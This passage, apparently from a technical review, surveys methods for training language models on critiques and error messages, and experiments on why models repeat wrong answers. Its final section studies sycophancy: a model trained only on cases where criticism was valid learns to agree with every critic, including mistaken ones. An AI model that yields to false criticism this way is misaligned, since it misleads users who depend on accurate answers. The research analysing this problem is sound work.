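Error messages alone brought the model to about GRPO's level, and it clearly beat GRPO only when the self-teacher could also see a successful attempt. No such attempt exists for a question the model always fails. Putting the failed attempt in the prompt did harm. The self-teacher's new program then produced the same test output as the old one 30 percent of the time, up from 10 percent. This fits the earlier evidence that models tend to repeat answers they can see.

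SDPO also depends on how well a model can already use feedback. Its advantage over GRPO was slight with the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size. The weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

### Training on the revised answer

A trainer can instead let the model write a second answer with the criticism in view, then train it to give that answer first. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, do this in a method called RLTF-SD. The update changes the probability of the revised answer given only the original question, and the advantage is

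reward of the revised answer − average reward of the first attempts.

If one of eight first attempts was right, subtracting the average of the first attempts gives a right revision an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = +0.875. If the average of the revisions were subtracted instead, and the criticism worked so well that all eight revisions were right, each would get an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing when it had the most to learn.

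Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with criticism from Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times its size. They tested a second method, RLTF-FM, which trains the model to predict the text of the criticism from the question and its own answer. The table shows accuracy on first attempts without criticism. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles about who is lying.

| | Before training | GRPO | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
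|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

The gains are very large on the puzzles but small on mathematics. RLTF-SD did clearly worse when the criticism was replaced with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, so the benefit depended partly on what the criticism said. Some of that benefit may be knowledge transferred from the larger model. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both turns, with the same criticism, reached only 35.2 percent on Knights and Knaves, so rewarding good revisions did little to improve first attempts on those puzzles.

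After their experiment with the three messages, Zhang and colleagues developed Critique-GRPO, in which the model revises its answers only when all its first attempts are wrong. The method adds some of the revisions to the group, with priority to correct ones, so a single correct revision leaves the group with a mix of right and wrong answers. Qwen3-8B scored about 4.5 points higher with Critique-GRPO than with GRPO, averaged over eight reasoning tests.

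That result may not carry over to smaller models. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that Critique-GRPO lowered Qwen3-1.7B's average score on six mathematics tests from 34.1 percent to 31.9 percent, while GRPO raised it to 45.4 percent. The comparison comes from developers of a competing method, who may have tuned Critique-GRPO less carefully than its inventors did, but a drop below the starting score is still a reason for caution.

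RLTF-SD and Critique-GRPO learn mainly from revisions that fix a wrong answer. If every first attempt and every revision is wrong, the advantage in RLTF-SD is zero, and Critique-GRPO still has a group of only wrong answers. In the experiment with three messages, this happened with nearly half of the questions even when the critiques were step-by-step. RLTF-FM still gets a signal from these questions because it trains the model to predict the critique, which exists whether or not the revision succeeds, but this affects the model's answers only indirectly. Song and colleagues argue that predicting criticism improves the model's internal representation of the problem in ways that a rare reward can't, but they prove this only for a simplified model.

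### When the self-teacher is wrong too

SDPO doesn't need a correct revision, but it does need the criticism to improve the model's probabilities. A persistent error gives reason to doubt that the criticism does this, because the self-teacher is the same model that read the criticism and still got the answer wrong.

The multiplication shows what could happen. Each row gives the model's probabilities for the two sums with the criticism in the prompt.

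| Effect of the criticism | Wrong sum | Right sum | Advantage of the right sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No criticism) | 0.90 | 0.08 | – |
| Large improvement | 0.20 | 0.75 | +2.24 |
| Small improvement | 0.80 | 0.17 | +0.75 |
| None | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Misleading | 0.95 | 0.03 | −0.98 |

In the last three rows, the model would nearly always write the wrong sum again, so all three would look like persistent errors. But the small improvement is worth learning. If training raised the model's probability of writing the right sum from 0.08 to 0.17, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts contains it would rise from 49 to 77 percent, and ordinary reinforcement learning could then take over. Self-distillation teaches the model nothing in the row with no effect, and it entrenches the mistake in the last row.

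Some evidence suggests that small improvements are common in programming. Hübotter and colleagues took nine LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3 percent chance of solving in 64 attempts. They ran SDPO on one problem at a time, so until its first success the model could learn only from error messages and failed tests. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 41.5 percent for independent attempts without training and 35.6 percent for a long conversation containing the feedback. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as either alternative to reach a 22 percent chance of success. After 321 attempts, it also solved one problem that neither alternative solved.

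At the start, the self-teacher could hardly ever solve the hard problems itself, and its accuracy after one round of feedback was zero on 78 percent of them. Even so, its rescoring improved the model enough for the model to succeed later.

Suppose, for example, that a program has three bugs. The first error message exposes one bug, and a model that fixes it still fails, but its next attempt produces a message about the second. Tests give unusually good feedback because their messages are accurate and change as the program does. A human critic who repeats the same objection may not produce the same progress. The sample was also small and somewhat favorable, because Hübotter and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of the methods had solved.

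### Writing the diagnosis down

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, tested SDPO on labeling financial terms in company filings. When they cut the rollouts per question from eight to one, the self-teacher had no successful attempts from the same group to copy from, and SDPO became much less effective.

The proposed remedy, RESD, has the same model write a diagnosis of each failed attempt before rescoring it. The model also adds general lessons to a list kept throughout training. When it diagnoses new failures, it marks old lessons as helpful or harmful, and the system removes those marked harmful at least as often as helpful. The self-teacher sees both the diagnosis and the list. On the financial task, SDPO with these additions and one rollout did better than ordinary SDPO with eight.

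The next table gives accuracy on new problems after training with one rollout at a time. In Manufactoria, the model writes programs in an unfamiliar language to recognize patterns of colored symbols. In the simulation tasks, it writes programs that predict how objects bounce.

| | Manufactoria | Simulation, easy | Simulation, medium | Financial labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 0% | 1.0% | 39.3% |
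| SDPO | 0.95% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 40.9% |
| SDPO, also trained on its successes | 0.57% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 50.3% |
| RESD | 35.8% | 4.3% | 7.3% | 53.7% |

The Manufactoria test had 132 problems, and each method answered every problem four times. The two versions of SDPO got five and three of their 528 answers right, and RESD got 189. The gain in the simulations was much smaller, and most answers there remained wrong.

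One Manufactoria problem required a program that accepts any tape containing the sequence BRBR. The first program referred to a state that didn't exist, and the diagnosis produced the rule that a program must declare all its states. The second program passed 84 percent of the tests but rejected tapes that began with some other symbol. The third fixed that and passed 96 percent, but went into an endless loop when the tape ran out. The fourth passed everything. A right-or-wrong reward would have given each of the first three programs a 0.

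RESD learns from successes as well as failures. It stores any successful program and shows it to the self-teacher if the problem comes up again. With all its parts, RESD passed 77 percent of individual Manufactoria tests. This fell to 51 percent without the diagnoses, 61 percent without the list of lessons and 60 percent without the stored successes. SDPO passed 38 percent. So the diagnoses mattered most, but the first successes also helped produce more.

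RESD also became unstable later in training. It improved faster than GRPO at first, even though GRPO used eight rollouts per question. On the easier simulation task, however, RESD's accuracy began to fall after about 60 steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with RESD and switching to GRPO once successes are common enough.

The same model wrote the failed answers and the diagnoses, so it could get more out of the feedback than rescoring alone had shown. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. To find an error, a model has to compare the failed attempt with what it knows to be right, which takes reasoning. It can do that reasoning while writing a critique, but not while rescoring, when it only predicts the next token at each position.

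They tested this on failed solutions in which other models had marked the first error. They measured how much extra context changed the probability of the 20 tokens after the error, compared with tokens after correct sentences in the same solution. A negative score means the context made the model less likely to continue as it had after its mistake. Scores are measured in units of the normal variation within that solution. These are the scores for the harder of two sets of mathematics problems.

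| Shown to the self-teacher | Qwen3-1.7B | Olmo-3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | +0.17 | −0.06 |
| Its own critique | −0.07 | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.2's critique | −0.54 | −0.62 |

When the small model could see the reference solution, it became slightly more inclined to continue its error, which is the misleading case from the multiplication. Its own critiques barely helped. In one logic puzzle, it quoted its wrong conclusion that Liam was a liar, commented "This is correct", and then copied out the reference answer, in which Liam told the truth. The larger model's own critiques worked nearly as well as GPT-5.2's. Writing a diagnosis can therefore bring out a correction that rescoring misses, but only if the model can make the diagnosis. Every critic in this experiment could also see the reference solution.

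Maniparambil and colleagues also tried training on all-wrong groups, using four logic puzzles that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in 64 attempts. GRPO solved one by chance. Training with the model's own critiques solved two of the three that GRPO never solved. Four puzzles and one run of each method are enough to show that learning is possible in such groups, but not how often it happens. Critiques also did better in a larger run with 320 puzzles, but there the model critiqued only groups that already contained a right answer.

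### Criticism that follows the student's steps

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared giving a model a reference solution with giving it criticism that followed its own solution step by step. The critic, which had 32 billion parameters, saw the reference solution, copied the model's correct steps word for word, and rewrote the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.

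Kara and Ersoy trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems. On new problems, its average accuracy was 35.8 percent with step-by-step criticism, 30.6 percent with the reference solution and 19.7 percent with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, each attempted 12 times, so the first two figures differ by 19 correct answers out of 360. They also picked the best version of each model by its score on those same problems, which inflates all three results.

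The advantages of individual tokens suggest why criticism worked better than the reference solution. Even when the model's solution was correct, rescoring it beside the reference gave nearly all of its tokens negative advantages, because the reference used a different approach and different words. This in effect pushed the model to change its style as well as correct its errors. With step-by-step criticism, the large negative advantages appeared just after the mistake, and the correct steps before it got positive advantages.

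Some of this comes from copying. When the critic wrote that a step was correct without repeating it, the negative advantages returned. The benefit also disappeared when an attempt had gone wrong from the start, because the critic had to write a whole new solution. This kind of criticism should work better on the multiplication, where almost every step is right, than on a base-16 product that the model has no idea how to do.

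Locating the error is not enough either. Maniparambil and colleagues split GPT-5.2's critiques of attempts at logic puzzles into a quotation of the faulty sentence and a reason why it was wrong. The quotation mainly made the self-teacher's probabilities change in the right place, and the reason moved them away from the error. For Qwen3-1.7B, the correction score, which is negative when probabilities move away from the error, was −0.62 with both parts, −0.47 with the reason alone and −0.16 with the quotation alone. When the larger Qwen3-8B rescored the same attempts, the quotation alone moved probabilities toward the error, with a score of +0.21. This method may therefore be unable to use a valid criticism that says only that the first addition is wrong.

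The correct answer on its own can be worse still. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* describes a method, CriticOPD, in which Qwen3-1.7B rewrites a failed solution from its last error after a critique by a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The student then learns the rewrite without the critique, guided by the teacher's probabilities. The average score on six mathematics tests depended on what the student saw while rewriting:

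| Shown to the student | Average score |
|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.6% |
| Critique only | 53.7% |
| A generic message | 53.1% |
| Correct answer only | 48.7% |

Ordinary distillation from the same teacher, with no rewriting, scored 50.1 percent. Providing only the answer led to a lower score, probably because the student learned to state the answer without a derivation that leads to it. The generic message still kept about two thirds of the gain, so rewriting the solution at all accounted for much of the benefit. The specific content of the critique added about 1.5 points in this single run.

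### Solutions from a stronger model

If a model can't find the correction even with good criticism, a stronger model may be able to supply it. The obvious method is to have the stronger model rescore the failed attempt, but the weaker model's text can mislead it.

CriticOPD measured this on 85 failed solutions to problems that the teacher could usually solve. Starting from scratch, the teacher was right 82 percent of the time. When it had to continue a failed solution from near the end, it was right only 29 percent of the time, and 35 percent of its continuations ended in the student's own wrong answer. When it was asked to list the errors instead, between 73 and 81 percent of those it listed were real, however badly it did at continuing. The teacher therefore shows a version of persistence too, since it can recognize a mistake and still build on it.

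A critique reduced the problem. Starting three quarters of the way through the text after the last error, the teacher could correctly finish 14 percent of the original solutions, compared with 67 percent of the student's rewritten ones when the teacher saw the critique. However, the critique included the correct answer, so the teacher may sometimes have worked towards that answer.

Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Where You Fail*, looked for the questions on which a stronger model helps most. They gave a Qwen3-1.7B student eight attempts at each of 57,000 mathematics problems. The student failed every attempt on about 9,000 problems, and a 4-billion-parameter teacher solved about 2,000 of those on all eight of its own attempts. Training the student on the teacher's scores for only those 2,000 problems, or 3.6 percent of the data, worked better than training it on all 57,000.

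Their method, RSTG, therefore uses ordinary GRPO unless every attempt in a group is wrong. In an all-wrong group, the teacher rescores the student's attempts, and the trainer multiplies the resulting advantages by the teacher's success rate on that question. If the teacher is right six times out of eight, the weight is 0.75. The scores on failed attempts are mostly negative, so they mainly make the student's tokens less likely without showing it a better solution. RSTG therefore also trains the student to imitate one of the teacher's correct solutions.

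| Student and subject | GRPO | GRPO plus teacher's scores on all questions | RSTG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 51.6% | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, programming | 60.0% | 64.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 64.9% | 63.4% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 71.6% | 79.0% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 27.4% | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, programming | 51.9% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

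In mathematics, using the teacher on every question added almost nothing or did harm, while using it on all-wrong groups helped all three students. The teacher's solutions include the working that a bare answer lacks. Imitation probably poses less risk to existing knowledge here than with isolated facts, because a worked solution is mostly steps the student already knows. However, Han and colleagues tested only mathematics and programming. The method also can't help with questions that the teacher gets wrong too.

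### When there is a correction to learn

A trainer can check whether a criticism is useful before training on it, most simply by sampling several revisions with the criticism and several without. If the criticism produces more right answers, the trainer can use those answers, as RLTF-SD and Critique-GRPO do. If all the revisions are wrong, partial results may show progress, as when a program passes 84 percent of its tests instead of none. Rescoring is then worth trying, preferably after the model has written a diagnosis.

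When there are no partial results, the trainer can look at the model's probabilities. Any added text changes these somewhat, so Maniparambil and colleagues compared the effect of each critique with that of a critique written for a different problem. A useful critique should lower the probability of the faulty step more than the unrelated one does, and leave the probabilities of the correct steps unchanged. The trainer must first locate the error, which is usually possible with the answer key and a strong critic.

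If the criticism doesn't move the probabilities in the right direction, self-distillation has no correction to pass on, and more rounds won't help. The trainer then needs a worked solution from a stronger model or a person. The same is true if the criticism is wrong. In the pill problem with the faulty label, a self-teacher that followed the criticism would train the model to replace 574 with 41. A model trained only on cases where the critic was right might also learn to agree with critics in general.

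## Whether persistence shows missing knowledge or unused criticism

A trainer who sees the model give 106,252 both before and after criticism doesn't know why. The model may be unable to do such additions reliably, in which case it should abstain, learn that it fails at products like this one, or get something it lacks, such as a worked solution. Or it may be able to do the addition but not have used the criticism, and then training on the correction has a good chance of working. If the criticism was wrong, the trainer should discard the episode. Lowering the model's confidence is the only response that makes sense almost regardless of the cause, because a wrong answer deserves low confidence.

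The main evidence for missing knowledge is that Tran's models repaired most persistent errors when given the answer but few without it. The evidence for unused criticism comes from experiments that keep the question fixed and change the rest of the model's input.

### An answer the model can see

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the tokens "a" and "b", adjusted to match its accuracy. They then asked for a final answer in a second prompt, which either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". This prompt also gave advice from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. The researchers had invented the other model, so they could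 choose whether its advice agreed, disagreed or was blank.

This design would not work with people, who remember what they chose and how sure they were. A language model has only the text in its prompt, so the researchers could know its first choice and its confidence while the model had no record of either.

The table gives results for Gemma 3 12B. The last two rows compare its final confidence in its first answer with the confidence that Bayes' rule would give. (The 12 percent is calculated from the published averages.)

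| | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Switched, no advice | about 12% | 0% |
| Switched, opposing advice | 85% | 39% |
| Excess confidence, no advice | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Excess confidence, opposing advice | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Seeing its own answer made the model more confident and much less likely to switch, although the answer contained no new information. Yet the model also gave opposing advice too much weight. If its first confidence is *p* and the adviser's accuracy is *q*, Bayes' rule puts the odds that the first answer is right at

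p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q,

so the model should switch only when *p* is below *q*. Advice with an accuracy of 50 percent is worthless and should change nothing. With its first answer hidden, however, Gemma usually switched after such advice if its confidence was below 0.77. For advisers with accuracies of 60 and 70 percent, the switching points were 0.92 and 0.96.

Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice moved confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. If a model's confidence is 0.80 and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees, Bayes' rule would lower that confidence to 0.63. A drop 2.58 times as large would lower it to 0.37.

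A model can therefore overreact to an objection and still keep its answer, because seeing that answer raises its confidence again. In the condition most like a persistent error, where the model saw its answer and received advice against it, the two effects nearly canceled out and left its confidence slightly too high.

When Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from a different model, the effect disappeared. The model switched 33 percent of the time when the answer was shown and 31 percent when it was hidden. Simple copying doesn't explain the effect. When the researchers replaced the model's answer to a trivial question about which of two numbers was even with the wrong one, the model changed it 74.5 percent of the time.

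Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them. But the advice opposed right answers as well as wrong ones, so these figures measure how often the models changed their answers, not how often they corrected mistakes. They show that a visible answer can weaken the effect of an objection, but not how many persistent errors this explains.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a similar effect in six open models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. They put each option of a multiple-choice question in either the model's own turn or the user's message, then asked the model how likely the option was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the option was in the model's turn, depending on the measure of confidence. The effect didn't consistently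 shrink as models got larger. It was 1.5 to 11 points in the largest Llama model and 7 to 46 points in the larger of two Qwen3 models.

### A failed call in the transcript

In *Feedback That Backfires*, discussed earlier, small models often repeated a failed tool call word for word when the transcript contained it. The study also measured how much of this came from the call and how much from the error message. It compared the log-probability of the failed call in three contexts: before the attempt, after the attempt with a neutral reply ("Call recorded"), and after the attempt with the error message. The total rise is then

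(neutral − before) + (error − neutral).

The first term is the effect of having the call in the transcript, and the second is the effect of learning that it failed. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest of the six models, they were 11.67 and 2.24, for a total of 13.91. Averaged over the models, the first term made up 83 percent of the total. The odds of each token in the failed call rose by a factor of about 2.8.

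If the models had used the error message well, the second term would have been strongly negative. It was slightly positive for tool calls and slightly negative for program repair. The models therefore made some use of error messages, at least in program repair, but the presence of the call had a larger effect.

Exact repeats averaged 19 percent, but the rate differed greatly between model families. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the failed call on 43, 41 and 27 percent of items, while the two Qwen models and the Llama model repeated it on 3 percent or fewer. The failed call still became more likely in every model. The researchers had made the failed calls by altering correct ones, which helps explain why no model wrote them beforehand.

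This study can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of authorship that Kumaran and colleagues found. The failed call always appeared in the transcript as the model's own action, so the 83 percent may reflect both effects.

*Feedback That Backfires* then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks with different versions of the transcript.

| After a failed call | Failures that repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
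|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also tell the model not to repeat itself | 24% | 58% |
| Replace the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Delete the failed step | 80% | 33% |
| Block the exact call during generation | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed step worked worst because it restored the input the model had before the failure. The model always chose its most probable next token, so the same input produced the same call.

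Blocking repeated calls reduced them by about three quarters, but the model solved no more tasks. It wrote different calls that were still wrong. This suggests that such a small model often repeated itself because it didn't know what else to do. Telling the model not to repeat itself raised the number of solved tasks by four without clearly reducing repetition, and the researchers offer no firm explanation.

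### Newer models and thinking

A model with at most 1.7 billion parameters is a poor guide to the systems people use now, and GPT-4o and Gemma 3 are also old. More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists in some larger models but that extended thinking reduces it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. They then edited the history to contain more or fewer mistakes. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more mistakes, and being larger did not reduce this effect. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by the earlier mistakes.

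Models can recognize contrary information far more often than they use it. *DERELAB* (2026) tests models on conclusions that new information can overturn, such as concluding that a bird can fly and then learning that it is a penguin. GPT-5-mini correctly labeled new evidence as weakening a conclusion 95.4 percent of the time, but gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20.3 percent of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1 and 14.9 percent. Some of the gap may come from how the models read the question, since a weakened conclusion can still seem likely. The results also changed with the order of the questions. Extended thinking reduced the bias in Qwen3-32B.

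In real conversations, a model often doesn't need the full text of its earlier replies to respond well. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary and had GPT-5 judge the next response. For four models, including GPT-5.2, the responses were often as good as those written with the full conversation, or better. In one example, a user who had received code for one method of plotting data asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that didn't belong in the new method when the old code was in its context, but wrote correct code when the old code was left out.

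None of these experiments gave a recent model valid criticism of a wrong answer and then varied only whether it could see that answer. Whether a model uses extended thinking also can't fully explain why it stays wrong, since Jiang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still fell short of its target accuracy with extended thinking.

### Recognizing an error and repairing it

To use criticism, a model must at least be able to accept that its answer is wrong and produce a better one. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested these abilities separately on 500 of the harder GSM8K arithmetic problems. Each model judged whether its own solution was correct and, in another test, tried to verify and correct it without outside criticism.

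| | Accuracy | Errors it judged incorrect | Errors it repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 82% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 10% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 57% | 17% |

GPT-3.5 recognized 137 errors and repaired 45, so it failed to repair at least two thirds of the errors it recognized. Claude recognized only 15 errors but repaired 43, so at least 28 of its repairs were of solutions it had judged correct. It apparently fixed these by doing the problems again. GPT-3.5 could usually work out for itself that an answer was wrong, so continued failure after a message saying only that would be weak evidence that it ignored the message.

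The detection figures cover only incorrect solutions, so a model that called every solution incorrect would score 100 percent. GPT-3.5 may therefore not have been much better than Claude at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The most accurate model had a low repair rate, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. By the models' own classification, 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22 percent of DeepSeek's. The explanation is plausible even if strong models are no worse at correction, because a model that gets 94 percent of problems right has already solved the easy ones. But DeepSeek repaired 5 of only 30 errors, which is compatible with a true repair rate anywhere from 6 to 35 percent.

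Results from newer models only partly support the paradox. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* reports outcomes from which one can calculate the share of errors each of five models repaired on a second look. On open-ended reasoning questions, Gemini Pro was the most accurate and repaired the smallest share, 9 percent, compared with 14 to 24 percent for the others. On logic problems that involve finding true-or-false values to satisfy a formula, it was again the most accurate but repaired all of its few errors, while the others repaired 50 to 74 percent. A proposed solution to such a formula is easy to check, which probably matters more here than the strength of the model.

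### Facts a model has but does not recall

Besides missing knowledge and unused criticism, a model may stay wrong because it has learned a fact but can't recall it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Oasis, who played their first concert at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to say where Oasis first played but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first concert at the club.

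Researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared and had it supply the rest. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking, they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent of them when asked. With thinking, models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

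The definitions make recall failures look more common. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four versions of a question, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. Facts from Wikipedia are also among the most likely to be in the training data. Even so, the results are a reason not to conclude from a wrong answer that a model lacks the fact. If the fact is stored, teaching the model to abstain keeps it from giving an answer it might have recalled after brief reasoning.

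### Finding the cause of one failure

A trainer can look for the cause of a particular failure by checking the label and the criticism, then changing what the model sees, one thing at a time. The check comes first because the later tests mean nothing if either the label or the criticism is wrong. For 1,234 times 5,678, a calculator gives 7,006,652 for the product and 96,252 for the first addition, so the critic was right. If the critic had been wrong, the trainer should have discarded the episode or corrected the label. This check doesn't show that the criticism was useful, since "the first addition is wrong" is valid but gives no reason.

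Suppose the trainer then samples 20 answers in each of six conditions, with these made-up results:

| What the model sees with the question | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Old working and a note about the error | 0 |
| Nothing | 2 |
| Two correct partial products, no mention of an error | 3 |
| The note about the error, without the old working | 13 |
| The note and a reason why the old sum is impossible | 17 |
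| The correct answer | 20 |

The second row is a retry in a new conversation. The trainer should sample with some randomness and allow thinking if the model will have it in use. Two successes in 20 tries suggest that the model can occasionally do the problem. At that rate, a group of eight rollouts has a 57 percent chance of containing a right answer, so ordinary reinforcement learning will often have a correct answer to reward. If 15 of the 20 had been right, the original failure would have been bad luck or an effect of the conversation, and the trainer could discard the episode and keep the question.

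If all twenty attempts had failed, the result would have been harder to interpret. Twenty failures would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 14 percent, and the model might answer a factual question correctly if it were worded differently. Retrying without criticism also can't show whether the model is able to use criticism.

Next, the trainer removes the old working and keeps the criticism. The critic's original sentence no longer makes sense, because "the first addition" refers to the deleted working. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) identifies the same difficulty in ordinary conversations, where deleting the assistant's messages fails if the next turn depends on them. The trainer can rewrite the criticism as a note that an earlier attempt made a carrying error when adding 9,872 and 86,380. The note leaves out the wrong sum, 106,252,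 which the model might repeat. The trainer can also keep the working but present it as someone else's, which removed the bias in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment.

With the same note, the model gets 13 answers right when the old working is hidden and none when it is visible. The model can evidently use the criticism, but the old working interfered. The note also reveals two correct partial products, but the model gets only three answers right when given those alone (third row), so most of the gain comes from the warning about the carry. This result supports training the model on the correction, using the 13 right answers as examples. It can't show that the model will avoid the same error in other products, which requires a test on new numbers.

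If hiding the old answer had made no difference, the trainer would have added evidence. This could be the remark that 9,872 is less than 10,000, so the sum must be less than 96,380, which rules out 106,252 without giving the right sum. The number of right answers rose from 13 to 17, which is within the noise, so the evidence may have added nothing in this case. If the model had improved only after seeing the evidence, it would have needed a reason as well as an objection, and the trainer should seek more informative criticism before concluding that the model can't learn.

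For a factual question, the evidence can contain the answer, as when a passage says that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. If the model then names Oasis, the passage may have supplied a missing fact, helped the model recall a stored one, or given it something to copy. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the fact was missing, though in all three cases the model should learn to look such facts up.

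Twenty right answers in the last row are almost no evidence that the model can multiply, because it only has to repeat the number it was given. A trainer can learn more by asking for another product with similar carries. If the model repeats 7,006,652 but fails on the new product, and the earlier tests did not help either, it probably lacks the skill. In that case, it should abstain or pass these products to a calculator until training on worked solutions succeeds. If the model rejects the supplied answer and defends its own, the trainer should check the label again.

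To test whether a model knows a fact, giving it part of the answer can work better than giving it the whole answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were longer than one token. The models could also correct most of these errors by reasoning first, which suggests that they had stored the facts. But Sok and colleagues caution that a correct completion doesn't on its own prove that a model had stored the fact, because the first token also narrows down the possible answers. The method doesn't help with the multiplication if the first token is a single digit, because the right and wrong products both begin with 7.

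Testing one failure under these six conditions takes 120 answers, which is too many to repeat for every persistent error in a training set. A trainer could instead test a random sample of failures from each kind of task and estimate how often each cause occurs. If the failures have different causes, teaching the same lesson for all of them would be wrong for some.

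## Whether a model can yield to valid criticism only

A collection of persistent errors is a bad source for teaching a model to give way to criticism it could have used. The critic was right in every case, so a model that gave way to every critic would get every case right.

### A rule that fits every example

Suppose each criticism proposes a new answer, which is correct if the criticism is valid and wrong otherwise. The table shows the final accuracy of three policies when a critic objects to every answer in a set.

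| Policy | 100 wrong answers | 100 wrong, 100 right | 30 wrong, 70 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives way | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| Never gives way | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| Gives way to 80% of valid and 20% of mistaken criticism | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If we test only on persistent errors, a model that always accepts criticism does better than one that can usually tell valid criticism from mistaken criticism. Training only on these errors would therefore push a selective model towards agreeing with everyone.

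Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken view. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences increases sycophancy when agreeable responses are overrepresented among high-reward responses. In a set of persistent errors, all the high-reward responses are agreeable, because a response succeeds only if it accepts that the critic was right.

A balanced set also needs correct answers that received mistaken criticism. In the multiplication, the model might correctly add 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252, and a critic might insist that the sum is 106,252. The model should keep its answer here and change it in the original case, and it can do both only by checking the sum.

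Valid and mistaken criticisms should be balanced in number and come in the same tones and lengths, with reasons that look equally good at first glance. If valid criticisms are long and detailed and mistaken ones are only "Are you sure?", a model can learn to follow long messages. The set also needs critics who replace one wrong answer with another, or the model may learn that the critic's answer is right whenever its own is wrong.

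### Training in one direction

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, nearly tested the selection problem directly. They had two small models argue over trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored a point for containing the right answer, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. They then compared replies to the same message and trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring one.

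One version of the training used only cases where the model should accept a correction, another only cases where it should resist a false one, and a third used both in equal numbers. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B ended up with the right answer on new trivia questions.

| Training | Right at first, other speaker wrong | Wrong at first, other speaker right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
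| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Accept-only training resembles training on persistent errors. After it, the model gained about 5 points when the other speaker was right and lost about 13 when the other speaker was wrong, though the results varied a lot over three runs. The damage was clearer in a separate test where an opponent argued for false claims. The model adopted 61 percent of those claims before training, 86 percent after accept-only training and 23 percent after balanced training.

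One of the three models, Mistral-7B, did slightly worse after balanced training. It accepted 59.2 percent of correct answers, down from 65.6 percent, but this drop is within the variation between runs.

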